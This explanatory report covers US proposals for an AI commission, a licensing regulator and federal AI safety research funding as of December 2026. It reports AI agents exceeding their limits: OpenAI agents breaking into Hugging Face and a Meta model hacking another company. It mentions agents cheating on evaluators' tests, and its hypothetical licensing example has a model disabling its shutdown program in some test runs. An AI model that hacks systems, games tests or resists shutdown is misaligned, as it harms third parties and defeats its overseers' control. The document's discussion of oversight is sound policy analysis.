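# Proposals for a US commission on AI safety, and federal funding of AI safety research

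## What a commission is, which federal bodies deal with AI, and how research money is voted

Proposals for a United States commission on AI safety are plans, most of them bills in Congress, for a national body to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some sponsors want a temporary panel of experts to study the risks and give advice. Others want a permanent regulator that can make and enforce rules. Rival plans would give the work to existing departments or to organisations that the industry pays for. Any of these bodies would need ways to tell whether an AI system is safe. Those methods come from research, and the federal government pays for part of that research at universities and in its own laboratories.

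### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Over the summer of 2026 developers disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, had launched unauthorised cyberattacks. In the best-known case, in July, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 12 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, published an essay urging a slower pace. WLRN reports in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* that the leaders of OpenAI and xAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind agreed with him. President Trump disagreed, writing two days after the essay that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and calling the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". In June the White House had already rejected "overly burdensome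 regulation" in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump accepted a voluntary accord instead, which he signed in September with six chief executives. It relies largely on internal and external auditors, and the Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that he has encouraged "self-policing".

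In the elections of November 3, Democrats won majorities that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January 2027. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That is weak evidence of demand for a safety regulator, since a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would give the same answer. A September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC is more relevant, as it found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". The Democratic majorities are too small to make law against the president's wishes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each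 house, which with every member voting means at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Every bill pending in December 2026 lapses when the old Congress ends on January 3, so sponsors will have to introduce their bills again.

### Two kinds of commission

The phrase "AI commission" can mean either of two quite different things.

An advisory commission is a temporary body that studies a question and reports on it, with no power to make or enforce rules. Congress has created more than 170 temporary commissions since 1989, according to *Congressional Commissions* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. That count includes some commissions that only organised anniversaries. A familiar example is the 9/11 Commission, which Congress set up in late 2002 through the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* to investigate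 the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. The president chose the chairman, party leaders in Congress chose the other nine members, and no party could hold more than five of the ten seats. The law gave the commission 18 months to report and then 60 days to wind up. The 9-11 Commission (2004) released its report on July 22, 2004, some weeks after the original deadline, and closed on August 21.

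A body of this sort can still have the power to gather evidence. The 9/11 Commission could demand documents and testimony by subpoena, and a federal court could punish anyone who refused. A subpoena needed either the agreement of the chairman and vice chairman or six votes out of ten, so neither party could issue one alone. But the commission could not carry out its own recommendations and had to persuade Congress or the president to do so.

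An independent regulatory commission is a permanent agency, led by several members with fixed terms, that can make and enforce rules. One example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974 to take over the regulation of civilian nuclear power from the Atomic Energy Commission. The president appoints its five commissioners to five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. Under Title 42 of the *United States Code*, no more than three may belong to one party. According to the NRC's *The Commission*, the commissioners write regulations on reactor safety, issue orders to companies that hold licences and decide legal disputes. The NRC can order a reactor's owner to repair an unsafe cooling system, whereas an advisory body such as the 9/11 Commission could only have reported that an airline's cockpit doors were too weak.

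Calling a federal agency "independent" used to imply that its members had removal protection, meaning that the president could usually dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service concludes, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), that Congress can probably no longer grant it to the members of any commission that wields executive power. That covers issuing rules for private companies, judging cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf. The Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection under a separate ruling of the same day. Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025, the first such dismissal in the agency's history according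 to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026). Congress could still give an AI regulator five members, staggered terms and a balance of parties, but the president could probably dismiss any member at will.

Some other bodies in the news are not commissions in either sense. Democrats in both houses have discussed new committees on AI, which would consist of sitting legislators. Lau and colleagues note that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel as of October, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. The president has his own temporary advisory group, the Super Intelligence Force. TechRadar reports in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* that the group has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. Its work resembles an advisory commission's,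 but the White House leads it, and Congress neither created it nor chose its members.

### The federal bodies

Several federal agencies already deal with AI, and any new body would have to work alongside them or take over some of their functions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests AI models for dangerous capabilities under voluntary agreements with their developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its emphasis. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security.

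The National Science Foundation (NSF) makes grants to researchers and is the main federal funder of university computer science. The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which have some of the world's most powerful computers. Some of the laboratories have also long done classified weapons work. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so its staff know a great deal about hacking that they cannot publish.

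The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy. It can write binding rules, judge cases in-house and sue in federal court, but it has no special mandate for AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and coordinates research policy among the departments. Lutnick invited its director, Michael Kratsios, to help manage CAISI, which tests AI models, in about April 2026, according to a report in The Information that CNA summarised in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

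The names of these bodies have become harder to follow. In late September 2026 Trump signed an order telling departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", except in statutory documents. CAISI now appears on its own website as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although much of its published work still carries the older abbreviation. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13 (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). For now the new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Researchers, however, have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence refers only to systems that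 match or exceed human abilities or could overpower people.

### What counts as AI safety research

AI safety research is research meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable and resistant to misuse, or to measure whether they are. It includes studies of why a model gives false accounts of its own reasoning and of whether a model's safeguards hold up against a determined attacker. Most AI research has other aims, such as making systems more capable or cheaper to run.

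Using AI as a tool to study something else, such as proteins, batteries or stars, is a separate category of research. The largest federal example is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform for AI-driven experiments, to speed up discovery. A budget table might well list such a programme under "AI", although its purpose is not to find out whether AI systems are safe.

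A single agency can do all these kinds of work. NIST's website lists a recent collaboration with the University of Maryland that used machine learning to investigate materials, which is AI in science. Another recent item describes a model that finds safe evacuation routes during a fire. That is safety research that uses AI, but it is not AI safety research, because the danger it addresses is the fire. CAISI's research blog has a post on how AI agents cheat on evaluators' tests. This fits the definition, because an evaluator who misses the cheating will misjudge the system.

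Safety research is hard to separate from ordinary AI research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also a better product. A grant for that work could reasonably be counted as either, so any estimate of federal spending on AI safety depends partly on how the person counting classifies such grants.

### From budget request to award

Federal research money passes through four stages, and each produces its own figure. Suppose Congress wants a programme of NSF grants for university research on testing AI systems.

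The law that creates the programme is an authorization. It sets out what the programme is for and may set a spending ceiling, but it provides no money. If the ceiling is $100 million a year for five years, the sponsors can announce a $500 million programme even though NSF has no money to spend on it yet.

Each year the president also sends Congress a budget request for the fiscal year that begins on October 1. He might ask for $20 million for the programme. Congress can ignore that amount, and often does, but the request shows what the administration wants and gives the two houses a figure to debate.

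The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that provides funds for a fiscal year. Congress might, for example, settle on $45 million, more than double the request and less than half the ceiling. If the two houses cannot agree by October 1, they usually pass a stopgap that holds spending near the previous year's level. A programme that had no money the year before will normally get none from the stopgap, so a new body can go without funds for its first months.

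NSF then invites proposals, has outside scientists review them, and chooses which to fund. Of the $45 million, it might spend $5 million on running the programme and $12 million on shared computing for the researchers, leaving $28 million for grants. If those grants run for four years, the winning laboratories share $7 million a year.

The law that created the 9/11 Commission shows the difference between authorization and appropriation. The act set aside up to $3 million for the commission, but the money had to come from funds that a different law, the Defense Department's appropriations act for 2003, had made available. The act also let the commission sign contracts only to the extent that appropriations acts provided.

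Money for AI research is often harder to trace than in the invented case. Congress tends to appropriate money to NSF in large accounts that cover many fields, and lets the agency decide much of how to divide it. A programme may therefore have no line of its own in the appropriations law, and anyone tracing its funding has to work out the amount from the awards.

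## Temporary commissions that would advise Congress

Congress has already created one advisory commission on AI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which ran from 2018 to 2021. It went through the stages that any new commission would face, each of which can fail in a different way: a founding law, appointments, staffing, hearings, a report, and the slow work of getting Congress to act on it.

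### From founding law to enacted recommendation

Most proposed commissions never get a founding law. Congress created the NSCAI in August 2018 through the defence authorization act, which passes every year, so members attach many proposals to it that would never get a vote alone. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (2023) as a free-standing bill with five co-sponsors from each party. The legislative tracker LegiScan shows no action after June 20, 2023, when Lieu introduced the bill and the House sent it to the Science Committee. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

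The 2018 act gave the NSCAI 15 members. The defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. The senior Democrat and the senior Republican on each of the House and Senate committees for armed services, intelligence and commerce chose the other twelve. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, became chairman, and senior executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also had seats. These people understood the technology, but they also had ties to companies that sell computing to the government, which made it awkward for them to advise the government on how much AI to buy. The most common problem at the appointment stage is delay. The NSCAI held its first full meeting in March 2019, seven months after the act passed.

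A commission then hires a small staff, borrows more people from agencies and requests documents. The 2018 act initially allowed the NSCAI up to $10 million of Defense Department money. An inquiry into catastrophic AI risk would probably have more trouble getting evidence than money. It would need test results on unreleased models and records of incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, and AI companies hold most of that material. A law can require federal agencies to answer a commission's requests, but companies can decline unless the commission has subpoena power, as the 9/11 Commission did.

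Hearings put evidence on the record and show the public why a new law might be necessary. The NSCAI did much of its work in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued. In 2019 and 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to release records and open its meetings. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives, researchers and others briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that neither the press nor the public could watch and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. They partly blame the secrecy for the failure of later bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data.

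That is hard to establish. Hickok and Rotenberg had opposed the closed format from the start, and Schumer's explanation is that Republicans walked away from the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg's comparison with the 9/11 Commission is more persuasive, because that commission dealt with intelligence secrets and still held public hearings. Rotenberg testified at one of them.

A temporary commission's report may be out of date before anyone acts on it. The NSCAI published its final report in March 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 21 months later. The NSCAI's mandate was national security, so the commission wrote more about competition with China than about people losing control of AI systems.

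Finally, Congress has to act on the report. The NSCAI had an advantage here because the leaders of the armed services committees, which write the defence authorization act each year, had chosen some of its members. Congress put NSCAI recommendations into those acts, but a count of them would mean little unless it showed how much of each one survived. Senator Heinrich's office traces one proposal, a national research resource that would give academics shared computing and data, to the commission's final report. Congress set up a task force to plan the resource, which delivered its plan in 2023. A bill to create the resource then cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in the last Congress but did not become law, and its sponsors have reintroduced it. Counting the task force as an enacted recommendation would be generous, because it gave no researcher any computing time.

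Congress can bind itself in advance, as it did when it needed to close military bases. It agreed that if the president approved a commission's list of closures, the list would take effect unless both houses voted to reject all of it. None of the AI proposals contains a similar provision.

### Four proposals, one of them about catastrophe

Lieu's bill is the oldest of four proposals since the NSCAI closed. In March 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, and LegiScan lists a House version from April. In July, Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026). The most recent proposal is *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) by Zoë Baird, who was counsellor for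 technology to President Biden's commerce secretary and is now at the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

| Proposal | Members | Subject | Reports due | Money | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission Act | 20, ten from each party | How to regulate AI | 6 months after the last appointment, 6 months after that, and a year after that | No sum named | Lapsed January 2025 |
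| Economy of the Future Commission Act (S. 4046, H.R. 8345) | 10 voting, 4 nonvoting | Jobs, education, tax, competitiveness | 7 and 13 months after enactment | $5.25 million | Referred to committees; lapses January 3 |
| Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act (S. 5130) | 17 | Ethics of federal science and technology policy | Yearly; commission ends October 1, 2032 | $2 million a year for five years | Referred to committee; lapses January 3 |
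| Baird | No number given | Catastrophic risk and the federal role | First report after 6 months | No sum named | An essay, not a bill |

Only Baird's commission would have catastrophic risk as its main subject. Lieu's could have taken it up, since the bill covered whether the government could oversee "powerful artificial intelligence systems with a general purpose", but the text never mentions catastrophe. Neither of the 2026 bills is about catastrophic risk. So the one commission bill that might have led to a serious inquiry into the danger is dead, and the ones still pending in December concern other subjects.

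Baird wants Congress to ask her commission what the federal government should do about AI, and which abilities it already has or urgently needs. The commission would also consider what the companies that build and deploy AI owe the public and how the government should enforce those obligations, how developers, agencies and allied governments should share information about risks, and which international agreements matter most, including any with China. Because NIST, which houses the government's AI testing centre, develops consensus standards and is not a regulator, she thinks the commission should specify what capacity the country needs and how soon it could have it. She does not say whether the commission could issue subpoenas.

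The National AI Commission Act proposed a commission to study some of the same questions. Its members were to review how responsibility for AI is divided among the agencies, recommend any new structure, and sort uses of AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risks. The commission lacked subpoena power, so if it could not get testimony or documents, it could only notify the relevant committees of Congress and "appropriate investigative authorities".

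The commission on jobs, proposed in the Economy of the Future Commission Act, would have the strongest powers to gather evidence. Its two co-chairs, a Democrat and a Republican, could sign subpoenas together, and a witness who ignored one could be prosecuted under the laws on contempt of Congress. The bill also appropriates $5.25 million for the commission, while the Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act only authorizes $2 million a year, which Congress would have to appropriate separately.

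In its interim report, the workforce commission would have to estimate how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each of the roughly 1,000 industries at the most detailed level of the official classification, and state how confident it is in those estimates. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who sponsors the House version, told MeriTalk that young people are terrified of losing their prospects to AI and that Congress needs to know whether they are right. The bill's backers include Google, IBM, and several universities and think tanks, according to FedScoop. The provision closest to safety is a request for recommendations on self-driving vehicles. The bill's request concerning a national strategy for federal AI research does not mention safety research.

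Cruz and Warnock's bill would create a different kind of commission, which their summary for the Senate Commerce Committee likens to earlier commissions on bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. Its members would defend the dignity of every person, regardless of ability or condition, and would monitor federal research programmes and proposed regulations for threats to that dignity. They would consider companies' unreleased models only indirectly. After rent and hearings, the budget might pay for about ten staff.

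### When the reports would arrive

If the new Congress revived all three bills and they became law on February 1, 2027, the Economy of the Future commission would have to deliver its interim report by September 1, 2027, and its final report by March 1, 2028. Party leaders could take up to 45 days of that time to choose the members. Four cabinet secretaries would each have to assess the final report within 60 days. Members could testify to Congress about their findings before the commission closed at the end of June 2028.

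Under Lieu's National AI Commission Act, the reporting deadlines would start running only once all 20 members were appointed. If everyone met the 45-day deadline for appointments, reports would be due in mid-September 2027, mid-March 2028 and mid-March 2029, and the last would go to a new president. If even one seat were never filled, no report would ever be due, so a president who opposed the commission could stop it by not making one of his eight appointments. Anyone reviving the bill should set its deadlines the way the other commission's are set.

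The Human Dignity commission would have until July 31, 2027, to fill its seats. The bill sets no date for the first annual report, but 2028 seems likely. The six months Baird proposed would end on August 1, 2027, if they ran from enactment. In October 2026, she hoped that the work could start at once and leave the new Congress ready to act by spring, but a commission founded in February would not finish by then.

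The leading model would probably change several times while a commission worked. It changed roughly three times in the twelve months from December 2024, though different tests would give a slightly different list. OpenAI's o1 was at or near the top of most public comparisons that December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a good claim to the lead from March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November. The Associated Press describes a larger change over two years, about the time between the founding of Lieu's commission and its last report. In late 2024 people knew AI mainly as a help with simple research and making images. By December 2026 leading models were solving long, complex problems on their own.

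Advances in AI during a commission's work would make some of its findings outdated but not others. A statement about what current models cannot do might be false by the time the commission published it. Whether a federal testing centre should be able to demand access to a model, or who should pay for an audit, does not depend on which company is ahead. Almost all of Baird's four questions would similarly remain relevant. The workforce commission's estimates for a thousand industries are far more likely to become outdated, because they rest on a guess about what the models will be able to do.

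Baird also wants Congress to require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies before any commission has reported. Lieu's bill included a statement that Congress did not intend the commission to hold up other legislation. This only partly answers the complaint about delay, because the statement is not binding and a legislator who would rather not vote on AI could still say that the commission should finish first. A president opposed to regulation might even sign a commission bill because it could delay other legislation.

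### The Aspin–Brown and 9/11 precedents

Baird argues that commissions have built consensus quickly before, when the government faced a threat that its institutions were not suited to. Her first example is the Aspin–Brown Commission, which reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War, when some in Congress doubted that the country still needed the CIA. Baird, who served on the commission, credits it with proposing that the agencies shift their attention to new threats such as international terrorism, years before most Americans saw how serious terrorism would become.

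This commission is a poor example of speed. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, but Congress didn't create the commission until 1994, and it reported in March 1996. Its diagnosis also had little effect on the basic structure of the intelligence agencies, which Congress left alone until after the attacks of 2001.

The 9/11 Commission is the better precedent, because Congress did turn its main recommendations into law. But the act creating the commission came 14 months after the attacks, and the report came 20 months after that. Congress passed the central reforms in December 2004, 39 months after the attacks, and passed a further set only in 2007, after Democrats had won back Congress. On the same schedule, the central reforms following the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would pass in October 2029.

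The 9/11 Commission also had advantages that an AI commission would lack. It investigated an attack that had already happened, the families of the dead campaigned for its recommendations, and a president seeking re-election endorsed several of the most important. A commission on AI risk would have to argue about disasters that have not happened, under a president who dismisses the idea of an AI takeover. These are also two of the best-known commissions that Congress has created, so their results are weak evidence of how an ordinary commission turns out.

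The fastest body in Baird's account was a task force on national security and information, which the Markle Foundation, a private foundation she then ran, convened in April 2002 independently of Congress. Within six months, she writes, it had produced a detailed plan for the intelligence agencies to share information, and agencies began to carry it out while the 9/11 Commission was still at work. This is an insider's account of the task force's influence, but its speed is easier to believe because a foundation does not need a statute, an appropriation or party leaders to appoint members. A foundation could set up a similar group on AI in January 2027 without anyone's permission, although it could not compel companies to answer questions.

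### Who would serve, and what they would add

Critics worry that party leaders would fill a commission with loyalists. In States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026), Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, said the commission in the Cruz–Warnock bill could turn out "fairly partisan" because one party controlled the whole federal government.

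The commission proposed in the Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act could favor one party, but only because of the president's appointments. Each party in Congress would control six seats, whichever had the majority. The president would fill the other five and would not have to consult the other party. Under Trump, Republicans could hold 11 seats and Democrats 6, and the Democratic victory in November does not change this. Members would serve five-year terms and could be removed only for cause. The Supreme Court's June ruling against removal protection probably would not affect them, because they would only give advice.

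The majority on the workforce commission would depend on which party controlled Congress. The majority leaders of the two houses would choose six of the ten voting members and the minority leaders four, so a law passed in 2026 would have produced a Republican majority and the same law in 2027 would produce a Democratic one. Lieu's bill did the most to balance the parties. It gave each party ten seats and required the president to pick four of his eight appointees from lists that the opposition's leaders supplied. An even split makes it hard to call the findings partisan, but it also lets ten members block anything the other ten want, and the bill has no way to break a tie.

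None of the three bills guarantees a seat to anyone who knows how an AI model works, a weakness that has had less attention. Under the Economy of the Future Commission Act, four of the ten voting members must be sitting legislators. The other six can be experts in AI, education, retraining or taxation, so all six could be tax experts. Lieu's bill lists computer science as one of four acceptable backgrounds and caps each at half the members, but sets no minimum. The Cruz–Warnock bill accepts experts in philosophy, religion, technology, law and several other fields. Vardit Ravitsky, who leads the Hastings Center for Bioethics and supports that bill, told States Newsroom that AI developers should take part too, since without them "the conversation is very limited".

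One remedy is to reserve seats for developers, as Baird would, but executives would then be advising on matters in which their companies have a stake, as they did on the NSCAI. The workforce bill instead excludes anyone with a "personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties, which might rule out most people who have worked at a leading AI company and still own its shares. A sponsor could reserve several seats for technical experts from universities or independent testing groups and call the companies as witnesses, under subpoena if necessary.

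Critics also say that a commission would repeat earlier work. Since 2021 the Senate has held closed forums on AI and issued a roadmap, and a bipartisan House task force has studied the subject. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, launched a Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which according to Representative Lofgren's office was to meet throughout 2026. Despite its name, it is a party working group, and its co-chairs include Lieu, whose own commission bill had failed. Lau and colleagues report that in November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which also plans to respond quickly when AI systems fail. The president's Super Intelligence Force is likely to report before a commission founded in February could make much progress.

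Another body that gathers opinions would therefore add little. None of these groups has questioned the companies under oath and published the answers. A commission with subpoena power and public hearings could do that, which is a good reason to judge any new bill first by the powers it gives a commission to collect evidence. Lieu's bill would need rewriting to meet that test, and the commission Baird proposes would need subpoena power, which her essay does not mention.

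### A committee of legislators instead

Several Democratic senators would prefer a new committee of Congress to a commission. A select committee has members from one house and deals with a particular subject, while a joint committee has members from both houses. Either could begin sooner than a commission because the houses can create them by their own resolutions, which the president cannot veto, though opponents in the Senate could still filibuster the resolution. A committee can also have subpoena power, and its members can vote on the laws they recommend, but few of them will be experts.

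In September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the Senate's leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress, according to his office. He made the request after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning about AI systems that improve themselves. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made the same request that month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado put the proposal to both candidates for Senate majority leader. In his letter, Hickenlooper (2026) asked for a committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology and to complement the existing committees. He also wanted a plan, ready on the first day, for outside testing of AI models and rules to hold companies accountable.

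Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, took up the idea and changed it. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) describes his plan for a bipartisan joint committee that would take expert advice and help write bills. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists advised Congress until lawmakers cut off its funding in 1995. That office would provide better technical advice than a committee or a temporary commission, since its staff could keep up with new models from year to year. According to IBTimes UK, Van Hollen also promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation within his first 100 days as leader, well before any commission founded in February could have reported.

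The resistance comes mostly from current and incoming committee chairs. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that moving AI out of his committee and others "makes no sense", according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health, education and labour, did not endorse the plan either, although he backed Van Hollen for leader. Like the incoming House chairs who are lobbying against a select panel, they have jurisdiction to protect, but they also have a practical argument. AI affects banking, weapons, medicine and schools, and the committees that already oversee those fields know the laws that a new statute would have to fit.

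Van Hollen tried to reassure them by saying the joint committee would not take over the existing committees' legislative work. That concession would greatly weaken the joint committee. The House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis, which Democrats created in 2019, could hold hearings and make recommendations but could not send bills to the floor, and in that respect it was an advisory commission made up of politicians. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence, by contrast, writes the annual law that authorizes the intelligence agencies. An AI committee with that kind of authority would be worth a fight with the chairs.

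On December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader by 38 votes to 12, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. The vote does not measure support for an AI committee. Schumer has not said whether he wants one, Lau and colleagues report. His spokeswoman told WFTV that he had been preparing an AI agenda with the incoming heads of the existing committees, some of whom would have to give up jurisdiction to a new one.

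## A permanent independent regulator for AI

A regulator could order a company to stop testing its models carelessly, whereas an advisory commission could only report the problem to Congress. Several politicians and campaigners want an agency with that regulatory power over frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and some of them want it to be independent of the president. Since June 2026, it has been much harder to make an agency independent by law.

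### How a commission would regulate AI

The regulator would probably be structured like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The president nominates the FTC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms, which run from one presidential term into the next, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The terms end in different years, so a new president normally inherits most of the commissioners.

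Congress would set broad duties in a statute and leave the commission to fill in the details through rules. The commission would publish a draft, take comments from the public, answer the important ones and issue a final rule with its reasons. That often takes more than a year, while the leading model changes every few months. A sensible rule would therefore state what a test has to establish and leave the choice of test to guidance that staff can revise quickly.

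Licensing is the strongest power such a body could have. A licensing law requires a company to show that it meets the standard and to wait for the agency's decision before going ahead, whereas ordinary consumer law requires the government to prove that the company did something wrong, usually after the harm. Inspectors would need access to data centres, test records and unreleased models, which the government's testers at CAISI now see only when a developer agrees.

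If a licensed company broke the rules, the commission could suspend its work, order it to disconnect a model, revoke its licence or seek a fine. Fines are the least certain of these powers, and an order to disconnect a model would be easier to defend. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people whom the securities regulator accuses of fraud have a right to a jury when it seeks civil penalties, and an AI company facing a fine could claim the same right.

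Congress could fund the regulator through an ordinary appropriation or through fees on companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all of its budget by billing companies for its reviewers' time and charging them annual fees, although Congress still has to approve its spending each year. Fees would save taxpayers money, but perhaps half a dozen American companies train frontier models, so the regulator could lose a large part of its income if two of them merged or stopped training such models.

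A company could challenge any of the commission's decisions in court. The judges would review whether the commission had followed its statute and given sound reasons based on the evidence, not whether the model was safe. They would also decide for themselves what the statute meant. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so if Congress left "superintelligence" vague, a court would define it.

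### One model's application

No bill sets out a complete licensing procedure, but existing proposals and nuclear practice supply most of the steps. Suppose a company called Aldine wants to train a model called Heron. Heron will have 500 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and will learn from 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two figures together and then by six to estimate the arithmetic involved:

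6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a licence for any training run above 10^25 operations. Heron's training run would use twelve times that many, so Aldine would have to apply for a licence before starting it.

Aldine applies for a training licence in January, with a plan for managing the risks and a procedure for shutting Heron down. Inspectors visit and find that Aldine's supposedly sealed test environment has a route to the internet. A similar mistake let a Meta model hack another company in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Aldine closes the route, and in April the commissioners grant the licence, which requires Aldine to report at fixed points during the training run.

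Training ends in August and the pre-deployment evaluation begins. Testers check whether Heron will help a novice make a biological weapon, break into networks or resist being switched off. It passes the first two tests, but in 3 of 200 runs of the third it disables the program that is supposed to stop it. Aldine retrains the model, and the next 200 runs are clean. If retraining had left the failure rate at 1.5%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of 200 clean runs in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean runs under conditions that resembled real use.

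The staff recommend approval with conditions. The commission publishes a summary without trade secrets, holds a hearing in November and votes 3 to 2 in December to allow the release. Heron may not act on outside networks without supervision, and Aldine must report serious incidents within three days and apply again if later training makes the model more capable. Aldine sues over the network restriction and loses because the commission had cited the three bad runs as its reason. The whole procedure takes eleven months.

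Decisions made while a model is being developed may matter more than the decision to deploy it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a student proposal from Dartmouth College by Verma, Salha and colleagues, would have an agency certify models for deployment but not regulate development, so as not to slow research. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before an agency that examined only finished products would have been involved.

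### What the proposals would create

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on September 23, 2026. One of the bill's triggers is the amount of computation used in training. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would immediately halt work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The company would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,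 Sanders* (2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice the threshold, so the pause would cover models far behind the leading ones of 2026.

The other trigger is capability. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. According to Stan, the bill they later introduced changed the first part of the definition to require that a system beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A model about as good as a typical professional at most desk work would have met the old definition but might not meet the new one. Neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field.

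The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" could have more immediate effects. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on systems that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), adds the ability to get into secured systems without authorization. OpenAI's agents did that in July, so the ban, read literally, would outlaw models that already exist. Stan, by contrast, describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to monitor, and the sponsors' summary refers to supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities". Congress would have to choose between these approaches, because that would determine whether today's leading models were legal.

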